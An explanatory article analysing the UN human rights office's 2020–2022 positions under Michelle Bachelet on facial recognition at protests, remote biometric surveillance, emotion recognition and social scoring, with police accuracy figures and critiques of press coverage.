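# Michelle Bachelet on facial recognition and remote biometric surveillance

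## What did Bachelet's office ask governments to do about facial recognition at protests?

On 25 June 2020 Michelle Bachelet, then the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights, called on governments to stop using facial recognition at peaceful protests until they had met certain conditions. Facial recognition is software that compares a digital representation of a face with others in a database and returns a probability that they match. Bachelet called the halt a moratorium, which, unlike a ban, ends once the conditions are met. The details are in *Impact of new technologies on the promotion and protection of human rights* (2020), a report from her office, the Office of the High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR). The report also contains a stricter instruction, never to use the technology to identify people who are taking part peacefully in an assembly. It is hard to work out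 what the office wanted, largely because the report contains both instructions.

Bachelet, a paediatrician by training, had served two terms as president of Chile and been the first head of UN Women, the UN's body for gender equality. She and her parents were once political prisoners, and her father, an air force general, died in prison (United Nations, 2018). She took office on 1 September 2018, according to UN News' *‘Pioneering’ former Chilean President Michelle Bachelet officially appointed new UN human rights*, and her term ended on 31 August 2022 (OHCHR, 2022). In September 2026 she withdrew from the race to become UN Secretary-General, according to New Vision's *Chile's Bachelet quits race to be next UN chief* (2026).

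A High Commissioner cannot order a state to do anything. The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *High Commissioner for the promotion and protection of all human rights* (1994), tasks the holder with making recommendations to UN bodies, advising states that request help and keeping up a dialogue with all governments. It also requires the holder to respect states' sovereignty and domestic jurisdiction. But the office's 2020 report interprets law that does bind states, above all the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty whose article 21 protects peaceful assembly. A government can ignore the report without breaking any law, but if the office read the Covenant correctly, a government that has ratified it and uses facial recognition on protesters may be breaking the Covenant.

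The Human Rights Council, a UN body of 47 elected states, chose the subject of the 2020 report, not Bachelet. It requested a report on new technologies and protest in resolution 38/11, *promotion and protection of human rights in the context of peaceful protests* (2018), which it adopted without a vote on 6 July 2018, eight weeks before she took office. Broecker and Freedman (2022), in *The Office of the High Commissioner for Human Rights*, describe such thematic requests as regular business. They consider the reports that High Commissioners produce without being asked arguably the most sensitive part of the job. Adopting the resolution without a vote did not commit any state to the conclusions the office reached in 2020.

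Peggy Hicks, the office's director of thematic engagement, and Mona Rishmawi, the chief of its rule of law branch, presented the report by video link at a press conference on 25 June (OHCHR, 2020). A police officer in Minneapolis had killed George Floyd a month earlier, and people were protesting in thousands of cities, according to UN News' *Digital tools being used to track people as never before*. Microsoft and Amazon had just announced that they would suspend sales of facial recognition to police forces, and IBM had said it would leave the business, according to the AFP story that ran as The Jordan Times' *UN urges 'moratorium' on facial recognition tech use in protests* (2020). Nine of the report's 54 paragraphs deal with facial recognition, and most of the others deal with internet shutdowns, the interception of phones, and tear gas and other "less-lethal" weapons.

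### The software and the legal test

OHCHR described facial recognition in paragraph 30. Software turns the face in an image into a digital representation, called a template, and compares it with other templates in a database. Each comparison yields a probability that two faces belong to the same person, and a pair that scores above a threshold set by the system's operator counts as a match. Police use live facial recognition when they compare footage from street cameras with a database in near real time. That database is usually a watchlist of the faces being searched for. Retrospective facial recognition applies the same process to stored images, perhaps days later.

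The threshold lets the user control part of the error rate. A police force that lowers it will find more of the people on its watchlist but also stop more strangers who look like them, and raising it has the opposite effect. A vendor's accuracy figure means little without the threshold used to produce it.

The office's argument depends on when states may limit the right of peaceful assembly. A restriction must have a basis in law (legality). It must meet a real need in pursuing a legitimate aim (necessity), and the permitted aims are national security or public safety, public order, public health or morals, and the rights and freedoms of others. Its harm must be proportionate to that aim (proportionality). The state must show that a restriction meets all three conditions, as Rishmawi repeated at the launch, and even a restriction that does so must leave the essence of the right intact. The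 UN Human Rights Council had added in 2018 that prompt, independent and impartial review should be available.

If police use facial recognition at a march and no law covers it, they fail the test of legality. If a law does cover it but officers could find their suspect by ordinary means, they fail the test of necessity. A force that scans fifty thousand people to catch one pickpocket would struggle to show that the scan was proportionate.

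### The case against scanning a protest

OHCHR began with the software's errors. It acknowledged that accuracy had improved remarkably, but said the software still produces false positives, in which it wrongly reports a person as a match. The police may then detain and prosecute someone who did nothing. Scanning a large crowd produces more of these errors. If the false-positive rate were one in a thousand (a figure chosen only for the arithmetic), a system scanning a march of 200,000 people would wrongly flag about 200 of them. Even if twenty people on the watchlist were there and the system found them all, ten out of eleven alerts would be false.

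A government can discriminate deliberately by using the software to profile people by ethnicity, race, national origin or gender. It can also discriminate unintentionally, because the software's accuracy varies with skin colour and gender. The office cited lower accuracy for dark-skinned people and for women. One of the two studies behind that statement, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested programs that classify faces by gender, which is a different task from matching one face to another.

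Better software could in time remove the errors and uneven accuracy, but it would not resolve the privacy objection in paragraph 33. OHCHR followed the European Court of Human Rights in treating a person's image as one of the key attributes of personality, so recording, analysing and keeping it without consent interferes with the right to privacy. At a protest, this interference affects everyone in view, because the system has to collect and process every face before anyone can tell which ones are of interest. The office called the interference "mass and indiscriminate".

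Crowds also used to give people anonymity. Police filming had already weakened that protection, but officers can identify only a limited number of people in ordinary video by recognising them or asking around, whereas facial recognition software can identify all or most of them. The office called this a "paradigm shift". It considered live use particularly problematic because police can track chosen participants during the protest, and because a wrong match may send officers into a peaceful crowd. It wrote that many people feel discouraged from demonstrating when they fear that the authorities could identify them and that they would suffer for it, a deterrent to lawful activity that lawyers call a chilling effect.

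This part of the argument gets stronger as the software becomes more accurate, because a government employee has more reason to stay away from an anti-government march if the system never makes mistakes.

It is also the hardest part to document. When a Mexican journalist at the OHCHR press conference asked for examples of victims, Hicks answered that nobody can ever count the people who stay at home out of fear. She said there were cases of misidentification but she did not have the details to hand. She mentioned arrests around the protests in Iraq, but said she was not entirely clear about the use of facial recognition there and offered to send examples later. Asked where police were using the technology on protesters, she named the United States and Hong Kong. These gaps are forgivable at a press conference, but the office was making a demand of every government in the world with few cases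 to show. Paragraph 38 of the report called for further in-depth studies of accuracy and risk.

In paragraph 35, OHCHR applied the three-part test to facial recognition. It wrote that whether using the technology at a peaceful protest could ever be necessary and proportionate "has been questioned", citing a study by the European Union's Agency for Fundamental Rights in a footnote, but it did not say that it shared the doubt. It allowed exceptions for police to record participants when there are concrete indications that serious crimes are taking place, or cause to suspect that they are imminent, and to use existing recordings to identify participants they suspect of serious crimes.

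The office then discouraged governments that still use the technology from doing so, and listed the safeguards they should provide if they continue. They need a clear legal basis for using it. They should delete all data immediately, except for segments that may be needed to investigate and prosecute violent crime. People should be able to see, correct and erase any data that the authorities hold on them without good reason. They should also be able to challenge any use of the technology in court, and an independent body, preferably a judicial one, should authorise its use. The authorities should always notify people when they may be recording them or running their images through a matching system.

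Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. OHCHR asked suppliers of the technology to carry out human rights due diligence, which means finding, preventing and accounting for harm to rights before and throughout a system's use. It complained that corporate secrecy keeps the public from checking vendors' accuracy claims. It also wanted companies to thoroughly assess the impact on human rights before any deal in surveillance technology.

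Bachelet supported stricter limits on exports of surveillance tools than she recommended. In paragraph 40, she supported a call by the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression, an independent expert, for a moratorium on export licences for these tools. The moratorium would last until technical means could restrict the tools to lawful uses, or until exporters could be sure of selling only to countries where an independent judicial body authorises each use. In recommendation 53(g), she asked only that the risk to human rights be a key factor in licensing decisions.

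### The recommendations

Item (h) of the recommendations to states, in paragraph 53, is "Never use facial recognition technology to identify those peacefully participating in an assembly". In item (i), OHCHR asked states not to record footage of participants unless there are concrete indications that those participants are engaging in, or will engage in, serious criminal activity, and the law provides for the recording with robust safeguards. This is in tension with paragraph 12, where the office approved of police body cameras as a check on police violence, provided that officers use them properly and continuously. An officer who films continuously at a march records the people in it. The office passed on a warning from UN experts about privacy but did not address the conflict further.

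Item (j) is the moratorium. States should halt the use of facial recognition in the context of peaceful assemblies "at least until" the responsible authorities can demonstrate that they comply with privacy and data protection standards, and that there are no significant accuracy issues or discriminatory impacts. They must also have implemented five further recommendations:

- (i) carry out human rights due diligence systematically, both before deployment and over the whole life of the tools;
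- (ii) set up effective, independent and impartial oversight, for example by a data protection authority, and consider requiring an independent body's authorisation in advance for use at assemblies;
- (iii) put in place strict privacy and data protection laws for the collection, retention, analysis and other processing of personal data, facial templates among them;
- (iv) be open about the use of recordings and facial recognition at assemblies, which includes informed consultation with the public, experts and civil society, and information on how the authorities acquired the technology, who supplied it and how accurate it is;
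- (v) where private companies supply or run the technology, request that they do their own due diligence and, in particular, make sure that its design and implementation include data protection and non-discrimination requirements.

Some of these recommendations are weaker than the paragraphs they are based on. They omit the preference for a judicial body, and states need only "consider" prior authorisation. The office also did not say to whom the authorities must demonstrate compliance, so a government could plausibly declare itself compliant.

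A larger gap is that the conditions directly address error, bias and data protection but barely address fear. The office did not require that people feel free to attend protests before the moratorium could end. A state could meet every condition, with an accurate system, a good privacy law and a diligent regulator, and people might still stay away from its protests. The due diligence in (i) should identify this problem if done honestly, and states remain bound by necessity and proportionality in any case.

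### Never, or not yet?

Unlike item (j), item (h) has no end date. If police may never identify peaceful participants, it is unclear how a government could use facial recognition at a peaceful protest even after satisfying (j).

Items (h) and (j) are consistent if (h) covers whom the police may identify and (j) covers whether they may use facial recognition at all. On this reading, police use no facial recognition at peaceful assemblies for any purpose during the moratorium. Afterwards they may use it, but only on suspects in serious crimes, an exception OHCHR allowed in paragraph 35. Such suspects can be present at a peaceful assembly. The UN Human Rights Council had recalled in 2018 that isolated acts of violence by some do not take away the rights of the peaceful people around them. The office never stated this reading, but under it neither item is redundant.

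If a camera records someone throwing a petrol bomb, investigators can later compare that one face with a database of police photographs. This kind of retrospective matching does not require a template of anyone else on the march.

Live scanning is harder to fit in, because to find a suspect the software must make a template of every face and compare it with the watchlist. On the wording of (h) alone, a defender of live systems could fairly reply that this does not identify people who don't match, provided the system deletes their templates at once. False positives weaken that reply, since officers who stop a wrongly matched marcher will normally want to know who she is, and will then have identified a peaceful participant because of the software. Correct matches are also a problem, because a man wanted for an old robbery who is walking quietly behind a banner is participating peacefully.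 The office allowed police to search existing recordings for suspects of serious crimes, without saying whether the crime must have happened at the protest, but a live feed is not an existing recording.

The bigger obstacle is 53(f), which readers of the facial recognition items can easily miss. In it, OHCHR asked states to prohibit "indiscriminate and untargeted surveillance" of people exercising the right of assembly, and to authorise targeted measures only on reasonable suspicion about a particular individual. This prohibition has no end date either. The office had already described facial recognition at assemblies as a mass and indiscriminate interference with privacy. Together, the two passages permanently rule out live scanning of a protest, however well a state meets the conditions in (j). Yet the office did not draw that conclusion. It called the practice "particularly problematic",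 which is mild wording for something one wants states to prohibit, and it never excluded live scanning from the uses that might resume. In paragraph 38 it welcomed both bans and moratoriums by cities, without preferring either.

Outside groups summarized the text differently. Privacy International's *New UN High Commissioner report highlights the impact new technologies have* includes the "never" rule but omits the moratorium, and adds that standards and conditions for deployment still need to be worked out. *New Tech Use and Impact on Assemblies*, a briefing from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), says states should "ideally" establish a moratorium, and treats due diligence and oversight as duties for states that already use the tools. That is close to the spirit of paragraph 36, but paragraph 53(j) makes those duties conditions for ending a moratorium. Media Rights Agenda's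 *UN Calls on States to Ensure New Technologies Protect Right to Peaceful* replaces "never" with "avoid".

Bachelet and her staff did little to prevent this. In the statement that The Jordan Times carried, she objected to facial recognition at peaceful protests "without essential safeguards", which is the conditional demand in (j), not the one in (h). Hicks, too, set out the moratorium in her opening remarks and did not mention the permanent rule. She did say that Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wanted an outright ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance by the police and other state agencies.

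### Subways and other public places

The call for a moratorium was also limited to protests. At the OHCHR press conference launching the report, a journalist asked whether it covered only peaceful protests or also places such as subways. Hicks replied that the report and its recommendation were about protests. She added that any use of facial recognition has to be necessary and proportionate, and that the standards for data protection, reliability, non-discrimination and prior impact assessment apply to every use. Rishmawi said that facial recognition is a law enforcement tool, and that when it follows people everywhere, the authorities treat public space "almost like a crime scene". Neither extended the call to other places. Hicks said a moratorium there would be consistent with the office's policy, but "we haven't officially called for a moratorium on those instances".

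## How did the 2021 and 2022 reports extend the position beyond protests?

In September 2021, OHCHR's *The right to privacy in the digital age* extended the office's call for a moratorium beyond protests. Recommendation 59(d) covers remote biometric recognition in public spaces, which means identifying people at a distance by face, gait, voice or another bodily feature.

The UN Human Rights Council had again chosen the subject, asking for an expert seminar and a report on how artificial intelligence affects privacy. Bachelet's office held the seminar in May 2020, a month before it published its report on protests, but delivered the new report three Council sessions late. Three of the new report's 61 paragraphs make the case against remote biometric recognition, while most deal with other matters, such as welfare, hiring and social media.

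### The argument in paragraphs 25 to 27

OHCHR expanded its 2020 description of facial recognition to include recognition by fingerprints, irises, voice and gait. It then repeated its earlier objections about misidentification, uneven accuracy and profiling.

The argument about fear had depended on protest, where someone worried about cameras can stay at home and the harm is that they miss the march. It was harder to apply to everyday life, because nobody can stay off the street for good. In paragraph 27 the office therefore relied on tracking. It said that remote recognition greatly increases the authorities' ability to identify and follow individuals systematically, and so undermines people's ability "to go about their lives unobserved". The office named freedom of movement among the rights at stake, alongside expression, assembly and association. A camera at a march can show that a woman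 attended it, but linked cameras across a city could also show which clinic, union office and mosque she visited that month.

The office offered little evidence for its claim that authorities across the globe increasingly use live facial recognition. It relied on submissions from two non-governmental organisations and described no particular deployment. In its conclusions, it called biometrics an area where states urgently need more human rights guidance.

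Recommendation 59(d) sets the same conditions for ending the moratorium as the office had set for protests in 2020. These include five detailed recommendations, which the office incorporated by cross-reference without rewriting them, although two mention assemblies specifically. A government that read them literally could promise openness about cameras at demonstrations but not in the subway. The office plainly did not intend this, and could have ruled it out by adding a few words.

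Outside protests, the 2021 report's position is purely conditional. The report does not repeat the 2020 instruction never to identify peaceful participants in an assembly, and it has no equivalent for people who are shopping or waiting for a train.

Paragraphs 45 and 59(d) also differ on what the moratorium covers and when it should end. In paragraph 45, OHCHR gave "remote real-time facial recognition" as an example of technology that states should halt. In 59(d) it omitted both "real-time" and "facial", so the recommendation covers gait and voice recognition and, on its face, the matching of stored footage. Paragraph 45 calls for a halt until it is certain that use "cannot violate human rights", a standard that no police technology could meet, while the conditions in 59(d) are demanding but achievable. Since 59(d) is the formal recommendation, it is the better guide to what OHCHR wanted.

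### What to ban and what to halt

The office did not want states to treat every technology in the same way.

| Technology | What the office asked for in 2021 | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Remote biometric recognition in public spaces | A moratorium until states meet the conditions | 59(d) |
| Social scoring of individuals by governments | A ban | 45 |
| AI that sorts people into groups on prohibited discriminatory grounds | A ban | 45 |
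| Emotion recognition by public authorities | A warning, with no ban or moratorium of its own | 28 |

Neither ban is in the list of recommendations. The closest item, 59(c), is a recommendation that states ban any AI application that they cannot operate in compliance with human rights law, and halt the sale and use of high-risk systems until adequate safeguards exist.

Press coverage and the office's own press release blurred these distinctions. The release, which Scoop's *Artificial Intelligence Risks To Privacy Demand Urgent Action* (2021) reproduces, sets out the biometric moratorium but omits social scoring and emotion recognition tools. DW's *UN urges moratorium on some AI systems* (2021) conflated social scoring with facial recognition, stating that the office had singled out systems that use facial recognition to rank people by behaviour. The office did not link the two, and social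 scoring does not require a camera. DW also described Bachelet as speaking at a press conference, but her words came from the release. UN Geneva's announcement of the event, *OHCHR Hybrid press conference* (2021), lists Hicks and Tim Engelhardt, a human rights officer, as the speakers.

*UN Calls Out AI*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, wrongly reported that the office had called for a ban on biometric identification, rather than a moratorium, and for a moratorium on algorithms that decide who is eligible for health care. *Citing human rights risks, UN calls for ban on certain AI tech* (Thorbecke, 2021) has "ban" in its headline but reports 59(d) correctly in the text. It also quotes Evan Greer of the advocacy group Fight for the Future, who compared facial recognition to nuclear weapons and said that governments must ban it, while agreeing with the UN's call for a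 moratorium. Campaigners evidently cared less about the difference between a ban and a moratorium than about whether the UN supported restrictions.

AP's *Moratorium Urged on AI that Imperils Human Rights* and The Nation Thailand's *U.N. pushed for moratorium on uses of artificial intelligence* (2021) make a subtler error. Both limit the moratorium to real-time recognition, a reading that paragraph 45 alone could suggest. Under that limit, police could still run recorded footage through the same software. AP's is otherwise the most careful of these accounts. It reports the ban on social scoring and describes the office as wary of emotion recognition, which is about right.

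### Emotion recognition

Emotion recognition software claims to infer feelings or mental states from faces or other bodily signals. In paragraph 28, OHCHR objected to authorities using it to decide whether someone is a security threat, for example when choosing whom to stop or judging whether a suspect is telling the truth. It said the method "lacks a solid scientific basis". Researchers had found only a weak association between emotions and facial expressions, and expressions vary across cultures and contexts.

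Its footnotes cite *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues. They examined research on whether anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have an expression that people reliably make when they feel the emotion and seldom make otherwise. They found that emotions and expressions are only loosely linked. For example, people scowl when they are angry more often than chance would predict, but they are often angry without scowling, and they also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. How people express an emotion also varies with culture and situation.

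This is a deeper problem than the errors of facial recognition. When software matches two photographs, they either show the same person or they don't, and engineers can train and test the software against the correct answer. For emotion, they usually have only the labels other people assigned after looking at the face. A program could reproduce those labels perfectly and still be wrong about what anyone felt. Police would then have to infer danger or dishonesty from the emotion, but many innocent people are afraid of the police.

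The review is about inference from facial movements, so it is weaker evidence against a system that also uses voice, words or the surrounding situation. The office could also have objected in paragraph 28 to emotion recognition even if it worked, but did not. Elsewhere in the report it wrote that inferences about people raise questions about freedom of thought, and a system that identified feelings reliably would surely be more intrusive than an unreliable one.

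The office said only that police use of emotion recognition "risks undermining" the rights to privacy, liberty and a fair trial, which is oddly mild given its own test. Paragraph 39 required states to determine whether a measure can achieve its objective, and a tool without a solid scientific basis would struggle to meet that requirement. Paragraph 59(c) calls for a ban on applications that cannot comply with human rights law. Together, these passages make a good case for banning police use of emotion recognition.

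### Social scoring and sorting by group

OHCHR called for a ban on "social scoring of individuals by Governments" without defining it. Its sources for the idea were a submission from the European Union, a study for the Council of Europe and a draft UNESCO text on the ethics of AI. The term normally means that a government both rates individuals on their behaviour or traits and treats them better or worse as a result. In remarks reported by AP, Margrethe Vestager, then a vice-president of the European Commission, objected to scoring that can close off a person's privileges in society.

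The office's reason for a ban was that some uses of AI inherently conflict with the prohibition of discrimination. The grounds it had listed in paragraph 9 include race, sex, religion, political opinion, social origin and property, but not behaviour, so the argument needs another step. Somebody has to decide which conduct earns or loses points, and conduct often follows from religion, opinion or poverty. A score that drops when a person attends a mosque or falls behind on rent in effect penalises religion or lack of property.

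The office had a related example to hand, though it did not use it for this purpose. In paragraph 31 it described a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, which let authorities combine data on employment, housing, education, benefits and health insurance. A court banned the system because it infringed the right to privacy. OHCHR added that officials had aimed it at low-income and minority neighbourhoods, which led to discrimination in practice. (Both AP and The Nation Thailand wrote that the report named no country. That is true of its passages on biometrics, but not of this one.)

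"Inherently" is a strong word, though, because a score that counted only unpaid parking fines would be hard to call discriminatory by nature. If the government used that score to keep someone's child out of school, the better objection would be that this was disproportionate. The office wrote that a ban would be in line with "these principles", and its preceding sentences cover necessity and proportionality too. In 2022 it made a stronger argument when it listed assessing people's conformity with social norms among the aims for which states have wrongly used public surveillance, because a scheme with no legitimate aim can be rejected without showing that it discriminates.

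The word fits the second ban better, because software that sorts people by ethnicity for the police discriminates by design. The Nation Thailand cited an earlier report that the Chinese company Huawei had tested a system to send police a "Uyghur alarm" when a camera detected a member of that minority. Huawei called the language used to describe the capability unacceptable. Such a system doesn't need a watchlist or anyone's name, so it falls outside the office's definition of biometric recognition, which requires comparison with a database. Without the separate ban, 59(d) might not have covered it.

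### The 2022 report

OHCHR addressed cameras again in *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2022), which has the same title as the 2021 report but deals with spyware, encryption and the surveillance of public spaces. It is dated 4 August 2022, when Bachelet was still High Commissioner, but OHCHR published it after she had left. Unlike the 2021 report, which was hers, it is formally a report of the office, and its recommendations begin "OHCHR recommends" instead of "The High Commissioner recommends".

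Stored footage gets more attention this time. In paragraph 39, OHCHR wrote that identifying people retrospectively can be as intrusive as doing it live, unless authorities use "utmost restraint". The claim is heavily hedged and came from an Amnesty International submission, but other parts of the report explain why it might be true. Analysts expected the world to have more than a billion surveillance cameras in 2021. Governments have been building biometric databases and linking them together. Clearview AI, a company that collected billions of photographs from the internet without asking the people in them, has supplied its search tool to thousands of law enforcement agencies. A live system looks for people already on a watchlist, but someone searching an archive can choose a target months later and reconstruct where that person went, including on days when the police had no interest in them.

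This removes most of the doubt about whether the moratorium includes retrospective matching. It is also hard to reconcile with the 2020 report, in which the office allowed police to use existing recordings to identify protest participants they suspected of serious crimes. The two positions are compatible only if such searches are rare and narrow.

In recommendation 56(g) of the 2022 report, the office asked for moratoriums on the sale and use of biometric systems that can identify or classify people in public places. The word "classify" is new, and emotion recognition sorts people by supposed mental state, so on a natural reading the moratorium now covers it in streets and stations, though not in interrogation rooms. The office had wanted a ban on ethnic classifiers in 2021, whereas 56(g), read alone, would allow them once adequate safeguards were in place. But the office did not withdraw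 the ban in the 2022 report, and in paragraph 52 it allowed biometric systems only if states can exclude discriminatory effects. Software built to pick out an ethnic group could not meet that condition.

The moratorium in 56(g) also covers sales to other countries. Bachelet supported a halt to export licences in the body of her 2020 report but asked for less in its recommendations. In 2022 the office included the stronger demand in its recommendations.

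The most disputable change is in paragraph 57(d), where OHCHR wrote that states should use biometric recognition in public spaces only to prevent or investigate serious crimes or serious threats to public safety. A police chief whose force uses facial recognition for serious crime could quote that sentence as UN approval.

The limit on purpose applies in addition to the moratorium's conditions, because a footnote to the same sentence lists the five recommendations from 2020 and the whole of 59(d) among the requirements that states must also implement. Under the 2021 report, a state that had met those conditions could have used live recognition to look for shoplifters, subject only to the general tests of necessity and proportionality. The 2022 report rules out that use. Paragraph 52 adds independent authorisation and regular independent human rights audits, where in 2020 the office had only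 asked states to "consider" authorisation in advance. It also requires that surveillance measures in public spaces be limited to specific places and times, and that no less intrusive alternative be available.

The position became stricter on paper, but the office also described for the first time what acceptable use in ordinary public spaces would look like. It put the most important qualification in footnote 112, where few people will read it. It did not define a serious crime, and in paragraph 52 it wrote "situations such as" serious crime, which is looser than the "only" in paragraph 57(d).

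The office could have set tighter limits on biometric recognition, as it did for hacking phones in the same list. It said authorities should hack a device only as a last resort, to deal with a specific serious crime or a specific act that seriously threatens national security. They should target the person suspected and get approval from a judicial body first. The office asked for neither a named suspect nor judicial approval for biometric recognition. It could hardly have required police to target only the suspect, because live facial recognition has to process every face in view. In paragraph 52 the office wrote that general monitoring of people in public is "almost invariably" disproportionate, so any permitted live use has to be an exception.

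### Xinjiang

On 31 August 2022, the last day of Bachelet's term, the office published its assessment of human rights in Xinjiang, the region of western China where most Uyghurs live. The office said much more about one government in this assessment than in the AI report Bachelet published in September 2021, which named no country for its use of biometrics. According to *breaking down the UN's Xinjiang report*, an explainer from the human rights organisation ISHR, Bachelet said that same September that the office was finalising the assessment.

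In its section on privacy, OHCHR (2022) described an alleged large-scale surveillance system that collects iris scans and facial images. The system draws on cameras, some reportedly with facial recognition, as well as checkpoints and access to people's phones and financial histories. A police database called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform appears to store data on individuals whom police can flag for possible detention. Police could flag someone for downloading Islamic religious material or contacting people abroad. The office concluded that the available material suggested "a consistent pattern of invasive electronic surveillance", and that the focus on Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities was likely to be discriminatory in intent or effect.

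The office's interviewees described checkpoints and roadside police stations, but its account of the cameras and databases relied mainly on leaked documents, journalism and research by groups such as Human Rights Watch. This is why the passage repeatedly uses "alleged", "reportedly" and "appear". The office also did not isolate the role of facial recognition. Its examples of flagged behaviour come from phones and personal contacts, so the assessment is better evidence of what a state can do when it merges many kinds of data than of what facial recognition does alone. China rejected the whole assessment in a response quoted by WorldECR (2022), calling it a "so-called 'assessment'" that smeared the country and exceeded the office's mandate.

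The office did not ask China for a moratorium, although it had already asked all states for one. It recommended that surveillance in Xinjiang meet strict tests of legality, necessity and proportionality, and that surveillance companies strengthen their assessments of risks to human rights. The general moratorium covered China, but Xinjiang was the most serious case the office had examined and would have been the obvious place to repeat the demand. Two years later, WorldECR's *UN OHCHR on China* (2024) reported the office as saying that many problematic laws and policies were still in place, without referring to biometrics in particular.

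Bachelet later ran for UN Secretary-General, which would have given her influence over the office again because the Secretary-General nominates the High Commissioner. Chile's government under Gabriel Boric put her forward in February 2026 together with Mexico and Brazil, according to Semana's *Michelle Bachelet retiró su candidatura a la secretaría general* (2026). She withdrew on 19 September, according to Teletica's *Bachelet renuncia a candidatura a secretaria general de la ONU* (2026). CNN Chile's *Michelle Bachelet anuncia que no continuará con su candidatura* (2026) reported that she had received one vote in favour and eleven against in the last informal vote.

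## Was a conditional moratorium the right demand?

Some regulators and campaigners went further than Bachelet and wanted a permanent ban on recognising people in public by their faces or other bodily features. Many police forces and some governments wanted to use the technology straight away, subject to rules.

In June 2021, three months before Bachelet extended her moratorium to all public spaces, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor called for a ban in *EDPB & EDPS call for ban on use of AI* (2021). The Board brings together national privacy regulators, and the Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions. They wanted the ban to cover faces, gait, fingerprints, DNA, voice, keystrokes and other signals, according to Fortune's *Ban facial recognition in all publicly accessible spaces* (2021). Computer Weekly reported their heads as saying that remote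 identification in a public place "means the end of anonymity" there. That objection would apply even to a system that never made a mistake. The Electronic Frontier Foundation takes the same view. Hicks had mentioned its call for a ban in 2020, along with Amnesty International's. In *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, Guariglia (2025) wrote for the group that the technology is too dangerous whether or not it is fully accurate.

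Mark Rowley, the head of London's Metropolitan Police, made the opposite case after his force won a court challenge. In *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, he said that the technology is accurate, that it had led to more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024, and that the question now is why anyone would choose not to use it. He asked Parliament not to over-regulate. Others on this side want more legislation than Rowley does. Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, proposed an act of Parliament for the general rules and main safeguards, with the details left to secondary rules that can keep up with the technology.

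### How often is an alert right?

Suppose live cameras scan 300,000 people, of whom 30 are on the watchlist, and the system detects 24 of the 30. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it produces about 300 wrong alerts, so only 24 of 324 alerts, or 7%, are right. If it wrongly flags 0.001%, it produces about 3 wrong alerts, and 24 of 27, or 89%, are right. An officer should distrust an alert from the first system, but has decent grounds to ask someone's name after an alert from the second.

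South Wales Police once had a system whose alerts were correct 7% of the time, the same rate as the first system. At events such as the 2017 Champions League final, 173 of its 2,470 alerts were correct, according to a copy of a Verge article on thevergetoday.pages.dev.

Police now report far lower error rates than the one campaigners still use. In the year to September 2025 the Met scanned more than three million faces and had 10 false alerts, a rate of about 0.0003%, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, used a rate of 0.1%, some 300 times higher, when it warned of 100 false alarms among 100,000 people, as IT Brief Australia reported.

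The table compares the South Wales result with three later ones. The Essex figures come from Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers*, and the Western Australia figures come from the Western Australian Government's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*. The British Transport Police figures come from *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), by the campaign group Big Brother Watch.

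| Police force | Faces scanned | Alerts | Wrong alerts | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Wales, 2017 | – | 2,470 | 2,297 | 7% |
| Essex, 2023 to 2025 | 383,356 | 61 | 1 | 98% |
| Western Australia, 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 97% |
| British Transport Police, 2026 | over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

The British Transport Police had about the same error rate per face as the Met, yet their only alert was wrong. The figures don't show whether the system missed anyone on the watchlist or whether none of them walked past. Police discover a false alert when they check it, but they don't find out when the system misses a wanted person. A force can therefore reduce its false alerts by raising the threshold for a match, and the published error rate will not show how many more wanted people it misses.

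Western Australia Police put their error rate at 0.00065%, which is nine wrong alerts divided by all the faces scanned. Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026) reports that Civil Liberties Australia disputes the calculation. Dividing by the number of alerts instead gives an error rate of 3%. The lower figure matters to a passer-by wondering whether the police will stop her by mistake, and the higher one to an officer about to stop someone.

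Even a low error rate can also produce many wrong alerts if police scan enough people. At the Met's rate, a network that scanned ten million faces a day would produce roughly 12,000 wrong alerts a year. Most would probably be minor. Of the ten people the Met's system wrongly flagged, officers did not stop four and spoke to each of the other six for less than five minutes. But Shaun Thompson, whom the Met's cameras misidentified in February 2024, told the BBC that the stop was "intimidating" and "aggressive".

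Retrospective searches have led to worse outcomes. British police compare a suspect's image with a national database of more than 16.5 million facial records, and the software lists the most similar faces, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. The top result can look convincing even if the suspect isn't in the database. In November 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales reported that some investigators did not know these results are only leads, and that officers had relied on them too heavily in a few cases (Bot Mutiny, *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests*, 2026). Police in the US city of Jacksonville made wrongful arrests after treating possible matches as sufficient legal grounds (McConvey, *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, 2026). Better software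 would produce fewer wrong candidates, but it might also make officers more likely to skip the checks.

### Who bears the errors?

*Gender Shades* (2018), a study by Buolamwini and Gebru that OHCHR cited in 2020, compared how accurately commercial programs classified gender across groups defined by both skin colour and gender. It was good evidence that companies were selling face analysis software that worked better for some groups than others. It did not test face matching, so it was weak evidence of how often police would stop the wrong person.

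Tests of face matching found a similar problem. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compared 189 algorithms. The algorithms were 10 to 100 times more likely to misidentify Black and Asian faces than white ones, and Black women had the highest rate of false positives, according to South East Londoner. Those results are now seven years old and a poor guide to any particular product. But the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, also found bias in the algorithm that police use to search the national database. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, said that in some circumstances the algorithm is more likely to produce wrong matches for Black and Asian people than for white people. It added that the lack of evidence of harm in any individual case was "more by luck than design".

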